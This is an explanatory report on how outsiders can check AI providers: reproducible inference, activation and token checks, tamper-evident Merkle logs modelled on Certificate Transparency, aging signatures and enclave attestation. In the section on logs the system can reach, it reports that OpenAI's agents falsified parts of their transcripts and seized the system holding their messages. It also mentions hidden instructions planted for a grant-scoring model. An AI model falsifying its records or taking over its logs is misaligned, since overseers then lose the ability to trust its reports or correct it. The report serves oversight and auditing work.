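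One remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, so that they group numbers the same way whatever the batch size. These batch-invariant kernels are slower because the fixed grouping is not always the fastest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a job took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the new kernels.

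LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster way to make a model's outputs repeatable. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary settings produced as many as 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic settings always produced only one. The average slowdown was 34% with two of the three sets of attention kernels LMSYS tried and 45–55% with the third. LMSYS recommended the feature mainly for debugging. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels add a fixed overhead however little of the work needs to be repeatable. If checkers only sample a provider's answers, most of that overhead would be unnecessary.

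The overhead of batch-invariant kernels may be falling. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V4 model, which it described in April 2026, around these kernels and reported that the overhead was minimal.

### Matching every bit without slowing the model

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, takes another approach in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). If batch size changes the rounding, the provider can record the batch size instead of changing its software. Cankaya has in mind rival states that have agreed to limit AI development but would cheat if they expected to get away with it.

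Cankaya ran models repeatedly on rented Nvidia GPUs with unmodified serving software. When the conditions stayed the same, so did the results, to the last bit. In one experiment with ten runs on each of seven GPU types, no run differed from the others on the same type. The exceptions were some models whose weights had been rounded to integers to save memory, where one kernel added numbers in whatever order parts of the chip finished. For everything else, the provider needs to record:

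- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format the service uses
- how it divided the model among several GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while the service runs, so in the simplest case the extra log is one whole number per step. The checker also needs the seed and the other settings that control how tokens are chosen.

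The checker does not need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote an emulator, a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor. In the main test, it reproduced all of the roughly 71 million intermediate numbers from one block of a small model, Qwen3-4B, as the model processed 4,000 tokens. It also matched a complete run of the model on short inputs. On very short inputs on Nvidia's H100, 37.9% of the numbers in one operation came out differently because Nvidia's library switched to a proprietary kernel. The emulator also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and which Cankaya says make up most of the leading models.

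Exact matching can detect a provider secretly changing its kernels, because the change will usually alter the rounding errors in the last digits of the results. With inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, however, batch size stopped affecting the models' results, so verifiers could no longer use exact matching to check whether the provider had reported the batch size correctly.

Emulation is slow, but the checker can sample. If a fraction p of the provider's records is false and the checker re-runs k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

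P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If one record in a thousand is false, a sample of 3,200 has about a 96% chance of including at least one false record, whether the provider has a million records or a trillion. Cankaya gets the 3,200 by drawing 50 batches of 64 requests. The 96% figure holds if false records are scattered evenly across the batches. If they fill whole batches, the sample is equivalent to only 50 independent draws, and the chance drops to about 5%.

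Cankaya estimates that the hardware needed is "tens to hundreds" of processors. That fits the smaller of the paper's two workloads, which needs about three processors, or about 30 with a tenfold allowance for the overhead of emulation. The larger workload needs about 275, or nearly 3,000 with the same allowance. That is still a small number compared with the processors in the data centres being checked.

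### Accepting small differences

Other methods allow the checker's numbers to differ slightly from the provider's and test whether the difference is too large to come from rounding. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider keeps a compressed record of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the final layer, because rounding disturbs these least, and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker feeds the finished text through the same model and compares the resulting activations with the record.

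Checking is faster than generating because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once instead of producing them one by one. In the first version of their paper, Ong and colleagues put the speedup at up to 100 times, but in the conference version they wrote only "significantly faster".

In the main test, four models each answered 2,000 prompts, and Ong and colleagues checked every answer against all four models. Every answer passed against the model that produced it and failed against the other three. TOPLOC also detected every hidden instruction they added to the prompts, such as one to praise tacos, and every case where the provider claimed 32-bit arithmetic but used a 16-bit format.

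These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose the pass marks after studying errors from some of the same experiments. One pass mark was also generous. It allowed up to 90 of the 128 exponents (the part of a stored number that gives its rough size) to differ, although at most 28 differed in honest runs across different hardware and software.

Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and a provider might well switch to 8-bit to save money. They also acknowledge that a provider could write the answer with a cheap model and use the expensive one only to produce the record. Karvonen and colleagues likewise argue that matching activations show that the claimed model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote it.

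Their own main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens instead. The provider and the checker use the same seed, so they add the same random amounts to the scores before picking the highest. If ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for token i, g<sub>i</sub> the random amount and T the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance matters), the software picks the token with the highest total

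z<sub>i</sub> = ℓ<sub>i</sub> + T × g<sub>i</sub>.

The checker recomputes the totals and measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest one. Suppose the highest total is 12.40. If the provider's token has a total of 12.38, rounding probably explains the difference, but a total of 9.10 would need another explanation. The checker then averages the shortfalls over many tokens, capping each one so that a single outlier can't dominate the average.

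When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues then simulated dishonest or careless providers. One used quantisation to save memory, storing each weight in only four bits. Token-DiFR distinguished this provider from an honest one within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC that high still allows occasional false alarms, so a checker would want to know how often they occur at the chosen pass mark before accusing a provider.

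Smaller changes took more tokens to detect. With Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed, compressed working memory or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the temperature change was harder to detect when two types of GPU were allowed, because results from honest runs then varied more.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does. It detected the four-bit weights from two tokens with the same AUC and sent 25–75% less data than earlier methods. Like TOPLOC, it has the weakness of not checking how the provider chose the tokens.

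*Verde* (2025) uses refereed delegation, which gives the same job to two or more providers and needs no statistical pass mark. If their results differ, a referee compares their intermediate results at the halfway point to see which half contains the first disagreement, then repeats the process within that half until it finds the first operation on which they disagree. This takes about 20 comparisons for a computation of a million operations, and the referee has to repeat only that one operation. For this to work, honest providers' results must match to the last bit, so *Verde* includes RepOps, a library of operations that makes the computation deterministic.

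*Verde* focuses on training, but the procedure also works for inference. The referee will reach the right result if at least one provider is honest, but will detect nothing if all of them collude, so a detection rate would mean little. Providers that rent the same data centre could also share a fault. The approach suits open-weight models, which many companies can run. The developer of a secret model is unlikely to give its weights to several competitors so that they can check one another.

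### What the checker needs, and what can still slip through

All these methods require someone the checker trusts to have the weights and the exact input. This is easy for open-weight models. Customers can ask a service to choose the highest-scoring token every time, which removes the need for a seed, and compare its answers with those from their own copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues did this with companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Such checks are worth doing because, in tests of companies serving another open-weight model, Kimi K2, some matched a reference version only 61–72% of the time when using tools. Such gaps can be honest mistakes. Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its service had degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anybody found it.

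If a model is secret, the developer would have to give the weights to a third party or allow the re-run on its own premises. Even a litigant who obtained the weights might lack the exact input, which includes any instructions the developer added out of the user's sight. The chat logs that the newspapers received from OpenAI had been edited to protect users' privacy, and a model may answer an edited prompt differently. The timing of the seed also matters, because a developer that could choose it afterwards might look for one that produced a convenient answer.

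Tolerances leave room for unreported changes. Cankaya measured how much by replaying computations on a different type of GPU without the emulator. Switching between two ways of quantising the weights produced differences more than 20 times as large as those between the GPUs, and changing the attention software, which handles how tokens relate to one another, produced differences five to ten times as large. Cankaya could not distinguish a different batch size from the ordinary variation between GPUs. A provider could therefore run extra work alongside the reported work, and a checker who allows tolerances might not notice. Karvonen's methods limit how much a provider can hide, but Cankaya is right that only exact matching stops a provider from blaming discrepancies on rounding.

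Rebuilding the software and re-running the model don't show what the developer's machines are running now. A developer can publish serving code that anyone can rebuild, but run different software on its own machines. It can also reproduce an old answer exactly after changing the model that customers use. To connect the rebuilt program to a live service, the checker needs evidence from the machine itself, such as attestation.

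### Audrey Tang's proposal for new models

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has suggested a way to build these checks into the release of a model. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (August 2026), Tang described helping SpaceXAI publish the software that recommends posts on the social network X. Releasing the weights could have helped fraudsters and would not have shown which system was in use. Tang sees the same problem when a laboratory publishes safety results for a new model, because outsiders cannot confirm that the tested model is the one they are using or that the test record is complete.

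The proposal has three steps. First, the developer would include a hash in the name of every version it deploys, and run the model deterministically so that others could later replay its answers. Second, it would run the published safety tests inside an enclave, which would record complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs. Third, it would place a copy of the model in escrow, where someone would hold it until an agreed condition is met. Tang's example is that publicly available models have already overtaken this one on every risk the developer tracks. Once the condition is met, anyone could check the hash and re-run the tests.

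Tang compares the hashes to those of proprietary operating systems, but is too generous in treating reproducible builds as already the norm for them. Even Debian, which publishes all its source code, has hundreds of packages that fail to build reproducibly. The naming rule doesn't depend on the comparison, though, and would take little effort to adopt. A developer can currently change a model without changing its name. If the name included a hash, a customer who saved the name with an answer could later show which file the developer said had produced it. The hash would have to cover the hidden instructions and filters as well as the weights.

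Escrow is the most original part of Tang's proposal and the least developed. It lets a developer keep a model secret now and have it checked publicly later, and expecting that check gives the developer a reason not to falsify its results. Tang does not say who would hold the copy or who would decide that public models had caught up. The model would stay sealed, possibly forever, as long as public models lagged behind it on even one tracked risk. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model on the market, or a litigant with a trial date, could not wait for it to be unsealed. Until then, Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs to show that the model behind the hash produced particular answers.

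## Keeping records that cannot be changed unnoticed

Re-running a model is a useful check only if the records of the original run are accurate. The developer usually keeps those records, and if it can edit them after a dispute begins, it can make them agree with whatever it wants to show. A tamper-evident log is a list of records built so that outsiders can detect such edits. The developer can still change its own files, but they will no longer match values that other people have saved.

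### From an event to a signed root

The simplest design is a chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. But to confirm that one old entry belongs to the chain, a checker has to recompute every hash after it, which is slow in a log with millions of entries.

Most modern logs use a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described in 1979. Suppose a company wants to log each command that an AI agent runs:

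1. Software around the agent writes a record of the command, with the time, the model's version and the result.
2. The software hashes the record.
3. The log puts the hash in the next free place in the bottom row of the tree. It hashes neighbouring pairs together to make a row half as long, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root.
4. The log's operator signs the root, together with the time and the number of entries.
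5. Witnesses, who are outside parties with keys of their own, check that the new tree extends the last one they saw, and co-sign the root.

Let h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>8</sub> be the hashes of the entries in a log of eight. Hashing them in pairs gives the next row, h<sub>12</sub> = H(h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>), h<sub>34</sub>, h<sub>56</sub> and h<sub>78</sub>. Hashing that row in pairs gives h<sub>1234</sub> and h<sub>5678</sub>, and hashing those two together gives the root, R<sub>8</sub> = H(h<sub>1234</sub>, h<sub>5678</sub>).

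An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the operator supplies h<sub>4</sub>, h<sub>12</sub> and h<sub>5678</sub>. The checker hashes the entry to get h<sub>3</sub> and then computes

h<sub>34</sub> = H(h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>4</sub>), h<sub>1234</sub> = H(h<sub>12</sub>, h<sub>34</sub>), R = H(h<sub>1234</sub>, h<sub>5678</sub>).

If R equals the signed root, the entry is third in the log. To pass off a different entry as the third, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

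Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) entries has 20 levels above the bottom row, so an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs 30 hashes. A litigant could check one conversation this way without seeing any of the others.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose a regulator saved the root when the log had six entries, R<sub>6</sub> = H(h<sub>1234</sub>, h<sub>56</sub>), and the log now has eight. The operator supplies h<sub>1234</sub>, h<sub>56</sub> and h<sub>78</sub>. The regulator hashes the first two together and checks that the result is R<sub>6</sub>. It then computes H(h<sub>1234</sub>, H(h<sub>56</sub>, h<sub>78</sub>)) and checks that the result is the current root, R<sub>8</sub>. Because the same two values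 lead to both roots, the first six entries must be the same in both trees. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, it could not find hashes that pass both checks.

An operator could still keep two trees, one for the regulator and one for customers. Both would have valid signatures and proofs, so nobody would notice unless the two groups compared roots. Witnesses make this much harder, because an honest witness that has signed one tree will not sign another that conflicts with it. Suppose there are n witnesses, and checkers accept a root only if q of them have signed it. Two conflicting trees need 2q signatures between them, so at least 2q − n witnesses must have signed both. With a four-out-of-five rule, at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest or hacked, compared with one under a three-out-of-five rule. Witnesses check only hashes, which takes little computation.

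### Certificate Transparency

The web has used logs of this kind for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to that web address. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements. Browsers trust dozens of these companies, and any one of them can normally sign a certificate for any site.

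In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. Somebody used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not tell the public. The news came out at the end of August, after a Gmail user in Iran asked about a warning in Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's sites. Most other website owners had no such protection and no way to find out which certificates existed in their names.

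The Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Käsper designed Certificate Transparency to help website owners find certificates they never ordered. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it as an experimental specification in 2013. A certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually a day, and the website sends these promises to the browser. Website owners, or monitoring services working for them, search the logs for such certificates.

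Browsers give certificate authorities a reason to take part. Chrome rejects publicly trusted certificates issued after April 2018 unless they come with promises from the operators of at least two logs to record them. Apple introduced a similar rule later that year, and Firefox did so in 2025. A certificate authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but most people's browsers will refuse it.

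The logs' best-known success involved Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec said its staff had created 23 such certificates, including this one, as tests. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

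In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found another batch of improper certificates in the logs. By March Google was saying at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec put the number at 127 and called Google's statements exaggerated and misleading. Symantec sold its certificate business later that year, and Chrome stopped trusting the old Symantec certificates in stages during 2018.

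Google was not neutral. Its name was on the first false certificate, it ran several of the logs, it made the browser that would impose the penalty, and in January 2017 it announced its own certificate authority. But nobody had to trust Google to know that the certificates existed, because they bore Symantec's signature and anyone could download them. The figure of 30,000 was less well supported because it depended on how carefully Symantec's partners had checked their customers, which the logs do not record.

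### What exists for AI

The most mature tools sign a model's files. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, has had a version for AI models since April 2025, when the Open Source Security Foundation released it with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list. A signer can use an ordinary key, or can log in with an existing account and receive a certificate that expires after about ten minutes. When the signer logs in, Sigstore records the signature in a public log, whose timestamp shows that the signer acted before the certificate expired. With this method, the signer has no long-lived key to steal, and a company can search the log for signatures somebody else made in its name.

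Nvidia signs models it publishes in its catalogue, and IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models. These signatures are useful when customers can download the weights and hash them. A customer who reaches a secret model through an API has no files to hash, so a signature on the weights does not show which model answered.

The IETF's work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) covers any kind of product and any claim about it. A company signs a statement, such as "this model passed this test", and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks who signed the statement, adds it to a log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone who gets the statement with its receipt can check both without contacting the service. The receipt shows that the company made the statement and when the service registered it, but the service does not investigate whether the model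 passed.

By early 2026, people had also submitted drafts to the IETF that proposed recording AI agents' conversations and models' refusals in SCITT logs. Anyone can submit a draft, so these proposals have no official standing.

Signed records of individual outputs are already common for images. Balan and colleagues describe C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin, and note that OpenAI's DALL-E and Adobe's Firefly create these records automatically. A cropped or resized image no longer matches its original signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but the checker must then trust that software, and an intruder who controlled it could sign anything. The record can also be lost when somebody strips the file's metadata. Balan had earlier proposed DECORAIT, a tamper-evident public registry that uses the image's appearance to recover the record.

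Apple has come closest to the arrangement that made Certificate Transparency work. Its Private Cloud Compute servers, announced in 2024, handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple lists the hash of each server software release in a public append-only log, and the phone will not send a request to any server that cannot attest to running a listed release. The phone thus has the same role as the browser on the web. But Apple makes both the phone and the server, whereas Symantec did not make Chrome. The log also covers only software releases, not the requests or the answers.

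The work is at an earlier stage for answers from leading chatbots. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to particular weights. At the same workshop, Anjay Friedman of the research organisation RAND led a session on logging a model's inputs and outputs securely and comprehensively, so that a checker could later re-run a sample.

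None of these systems gives outsiders a log of what a leading developer's agents do on its own machines. Building the Merkle tree would be the easy part, since the method is decades old. Enforcing logging would be harder, because browsers can reject a certificate that hasn't been logged, but an agent's command takes effect whether or not anybody logs it.

### How a log can mislead

Symantec's signature on a certificate for google.com was genuine, but the certificate was false because Google had never approved it. An AI developer could likewise log an answer that its model never gave. Nobody could detect this from the log alone, but a customer who kept a signed copy of the real answer could expose it.

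An event that nobody logged leaves no trace in the tree. An outsider can reveal the omission if they have evidence of the event, such as an answer a customer received for which the developer cannot produce an inclusion proof. Otherwise, the checker needs evidence from another source, such as measurements of how much computing the developer did.

If an operator shows different versions of a log to different people, two signed roots for the same number of entries but with different hashes prove that something is wrong. Anyone can check them without access to the log. But an accident can also produce a mismatch. In 2021, a single flipped bit corrupted one hash in Yeti 2022, a certificate log run by the company DigiCert. Monitors noticed because the entries no longer produced the signed root. DigiCert could not repair the log without contradicting its own signature, so the log stopped taking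 new certificates. Websites were largely unaffected because their certificates also had promises from other logs. An AI developer with only one log would have no backup, and its opponent would be quick to call the accident tampering.

Someone who steals a signing key can sign false entries, and the key's owner can disown true ones by blaming a thief. In May 2020 intruders reached a server that held the signing key of another DigiCert log. DigiCert did not think they had used the key, but browsers still needed a date after which they would stop relying on the log's promises. Co-signed roots make such a date meaningful, because a thief who takes a log's key in May cannot change a root that witnesses saved in April, and a developer that reports a theft in May cannot easily disown an entry from April.

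Dates can mislead as well. WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, issued certificates in 2016 but dated them December 2015, because browsers had banned new certificates of that type from January. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, investigated and stopped trusting WoSign's new certificates. A witnessed root would expose this kind of backdating, because it shows when outsiders first saw an entry. But it only sets a latest possible date. A developer could write a flattering record on Friday about something its agent did on Monday, and the log would correctly show that the record arrived on Friday. Shortening the permitted delay between an action and its record gives the developer less time to invent something. To show that a record is no older than its stated date, the developer can include a value that nobody could have predicted earlier, such as that day's closing share prices.

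Permanent records also conflict with privacy. Certificate logs have exposed the names of companies' internal servers, and conversations with a chatbot are far more sensitive. European law often gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, but data cannot easily be removed from an append-only log. The usual solution is to log only a commitment to each record and keep the record and its random number elsewhere. If a user asks for deletion, the company destroys both, although lawyers may still argue over whether the remaining hash counts as personal data. A company could also destroy an embarrassing record and claim it did so to protect privacy. The log would at least show that a record once existed in that place and that the company can no longer produce it.

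### Signatures weaken with age

A court may have to judge a record that a developer signed ten years earlier. The signature is good evidence only if forging it is still impractical, and forgery gets easier as computers and mathematics improve.

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes still in use, shows how this happens. Its security depends largely on the difficulty of factoring, or finding the two large prime numbers multiplied to make the public key. In September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt factoring software to graphics processors. He factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in ten days with about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). It was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Ordinary computers were still far from being able to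 factor the 2,048-bit keys common today.

That same month, another group forged a signature for a 1,024-bit key without factoring it, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*. The forgery took five months and the equivalent of 1,380 years on one processor core. In November, cryptographers from Google DeepMind, the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria cut the computation to 391 core-years. Two AI agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments, and the final computation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports these figures and attributes the gain mainly to better code and organisation. Factoring the same key would take an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years, more than a thousand times as much computation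 as the forgery now takes.

This attack poses a limited threat to old records because the forger first needs the signing system to answer about four billion requests. DeepMind's test used a software imitation of such a system. If the owner retired the key years ago, an outsider would have needed to collect the answers while the key was still in use. The owner never needed the attack, since it had the key all along.

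DeepMind's other November result matters more for archives, because factoring requires only the public key. The result is a way to share preparatory work among many 1,024-bit keys. The preparation takes about as much work as breaking one key does now, and each key then takes roughly a thirtieth of that. By that estimate, breaking 30 keys would take about as much work as breaking two does now. Nobody has implemented the method, and the saving is estimated from a mathematical model. The US standards agency NIST no longer allows new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still allows people to check old ones. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. TechSpot adds that September's technique lowers the estimated security of those longer keys in some uses.

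A larger doubt arose on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told those responsible for classified systems to hurry their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies said they would move their systems to the new schemes by mid-2027. They did not say which schemes are weak. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the experts who know are sworn to secrecy.

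Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's wording that P-256 and Ed25519, which both use 256-bit elliptic curves, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The advisory tells organisations to look for certain schemes in their systems, and its list includes these two by implication. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred longer keys and would have produced a similar list without any new attack. This is a good objection, and the public evidence is not enough to show who is right. The answer is especially important for logs, because the 2013 specification for Certificate Transparency allows log operators only P-256 or RSA, Sigstore uses P-256 by default, and witnesses commonly sign with Ed25519. If Valsorda is right, it could become feasible to forge both roots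 and co-signatures at the same time.

The replacements will need watching too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that an Anthropic researcher working with an AI model found an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a future post-quantum standard. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind some of NIST's finished standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers judged that this attack would need far more computing resources than those already known, which are themselves impractical. They still recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems that let people replace a scheme quickly. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said it remained confident in its standards.

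A Merkle tree makes it fairly easy to replace the signature scheme. The tree uses only hashes, and SLH-DSA, one of the NIST standards that Anthropic and OpenAI describe as unaffected, is also built from hash functions. So the announcement gives reason to doubt only the signature on the tree's root, not the tree itself. An operator can sign the current root again with a newer scheme, and that one signature covers every entry below it. The operator has to do this before the old scheme fails, because a signature added later cannot show whether an entry is genuine or a forger recently added it.

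A copy of the root that needs no signature also helps. In 1995 the American company Surety began printing a weekly hash of its customers' timestamped documents in the classified advertisements of the New York Times. To alter one of those documents unnoticed, a forger would have to produce a version with a matching hash or replace the newspapers in libraries.

### A log that the system can reach

These protections start only when a record enters the log. If the system under investigation writes its own records, it can write false ones, which the tree will then preserve. If it can't write records but can access the log's storage, it may still be able to delete recent entries or block new ones.

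The Dutch security company Fox-IT ran into this problem when it investigated the break-in at DigiNotar. It found that DigiNotar had generally kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and that somebody had tampered with the logs. Fox-IT could use the surviving entries as clues to what the intruder had done, but it could not take a lack of suspicious entries as a sign that nothing had happened. OpenAI's investigation ran into a similar problem 15 years later, because the company's agents had falsified parts of their transcripts and gained control of the system that held their messages.

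Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a partial remedy in 1998. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

K<sub>i+1</sub> = H(K<sub>i</sub>).

Someone outside keeps the first key and can recompute all the others. An intruder who takes over at entry 500 gets the current key but cannot work backwards to earlier ones, so the holder of the first key can detect any change to the first 499 entries. The intruder can write anything from entry 500 onwards. The method protects a company's records from an intruder or a misbehaving agent, but it does not protect a regulator from the company, which could have kept a copy of the first key.

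Outside witnesses also protect against the company, provided they receive the roots often. If they co-sign every ten minutes, an agent that seizes the log can rewrite at most the last ten minutes without detection, though it still controls what enters the log from then on. Recording the agent's commands on a separate machine as they pass through the network is safer than recording them on the agent's own computer, because the agent would have to break into that machine as well. But the developer usually owns both machines. *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly concludes that in disputes between states, evidence generated inside an adversary's data centre is unlikely to be enough on its own, even when it comes from trusted hardware.

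## Attesting to what runs on a machine

Outsiders can examine a reproducible build, and a signed log preserves what the developer recorded about it, but the developer's servers could be running different software. Remote attestation provides evidence from the server's processor, which signs a statement about the software in its enclave, or protected area. The machine's operator should be unable to forge that signature.

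*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an operator could cheat someone who runs a program on its machines. The operator could read the data, or it could run a different program and return false results. Enclaves encrypt their memory to prevent the operator from reading the data, and they use attestation to expose a substituted program.

### From the chip's key to the checker's decision

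The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate vouching for the matching public key. A regulator who wants to check a developer's server can then proceed as follows:

1. The server starts the enclave. The chip hashes the first layer of software before running it, and each layer hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware (the low-level software that starts the machine) up to the application.
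2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for encrypted communication and keeps the private one to itself.
3. The regulator sends the enclave a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the combined hash of the software, called the measurement, along with the random number and the enclave's new public key.
5. The regulator checks the signature and follows the certificates up to the manufacturer.
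6. The regulator confirms that the random number is its own and compares the measurement with that of a build it has examined. If either is wrong, it sends no data.

The measurement is usually a chain of hashes. If s<sub>i</sub> is the i-th piece of software to load, then

m<sub>i</sub> = H(m<sub>i−1</sub>, H(s<sub>i</sub>)).

Changing any piece of software changes the final value. Malicious software cannot hide, because the layer below hashes it before it runs.

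The random number prevents the developer from replaying a report that the chip signed before the software changed. The report also contains the enclave's public key, which the regulator can use to encrypt its data so that only the attested software can read it. Without the key, the report would show that a genuine enclave was running the right software somewhere, but the regulator might be sending its data to another machine.

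### What the measurement leaves out

A model's weights are usually too large to include in the software image, so the developer loads them after the enclave has started. The measurement covers them only if the software inside the enclave hashes them and adds the result to a signed report. Otherwise, a checker learns which program is running but not which model it serves.

The chip also measures software as it loads, but the software can change afterwards. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote login, where an administrator could alter the code after the chip had signed the report. The enclave's operating system therefore needs remote login disabled and network access tightly restricted. Later in the paper, they speculate that if an advanced model tampered with its own weights or test environment, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt at once.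 The enclave would have to keep measuring itself while it ran, and their description of measurement does not explain how it would do that.

Someone could also change the input before it reaches the enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for a public agency that uses a model to help score grant applications. The system signs a record that links the application as submitted, the cleaned-up text that the model read, the model, the scoring rubric and the output. A rejected applicant could confirm that the record contains the hash of the right file. But the agency cleans the text outside the enclave, to remove hidden instructions applicants might have planted for the model. An auditor would have to repeat the cleaning to be sure that the agency had removed nothing else.

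According to Bicakci, attestation can show that the declared model and rubric processed a particular input, but not that the resulting score was fair.

### What current chips support

Early enclaves protected a single program and had little memory. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves can each protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Nvidia added similar protection to its H100 GPU. The processor and the GPU need separate attestations, because a genuine processor could pass secret data to an unprotected GPU. The experiments in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for example, used Intel's software to attest the processor and an online Nvidia service to attest the GPU.

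The protection adds little overhead in ordinary use. Trask and colleagues cite a figure from Nvidia of less than 5% extra computation. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) put it at about 5–7%. They work for Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting. They explain that the GPU itself runs at full speed and that the delay comes from encrypting the data that passes between it and the processor.

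Model size is a harder limit. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current systems are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The H100 in the Gemini trial described below has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with two trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, would need 50 such GPUs just to hold its four terabytes of weights. Such a model has to run across several machines, which means attesting every chip and encrypting every link between them.

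The number of GPUs an enclave can span is growing. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) stated that enclaves could not span more than one GPU. By June 2026, Tinfoil's enclaves were running GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next milestone.

### Two secrets in one enclave

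An enclave normally protects one customer from a cloud company, but in a safety test both parties may need protection. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements neglect the evaluator's need for privacy, and that outsiders find it harder to trust an evaluator that can't keep secrets from the developer.

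Trask and colleagues start from a standard puzzle in cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could agree on a short public program that compares two numbers and then erases them, check that an enclave is running it, and each send in a balance. An AI test is more complicated because the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading it may both be secret, and neither side wants to approve a program it cannot read.

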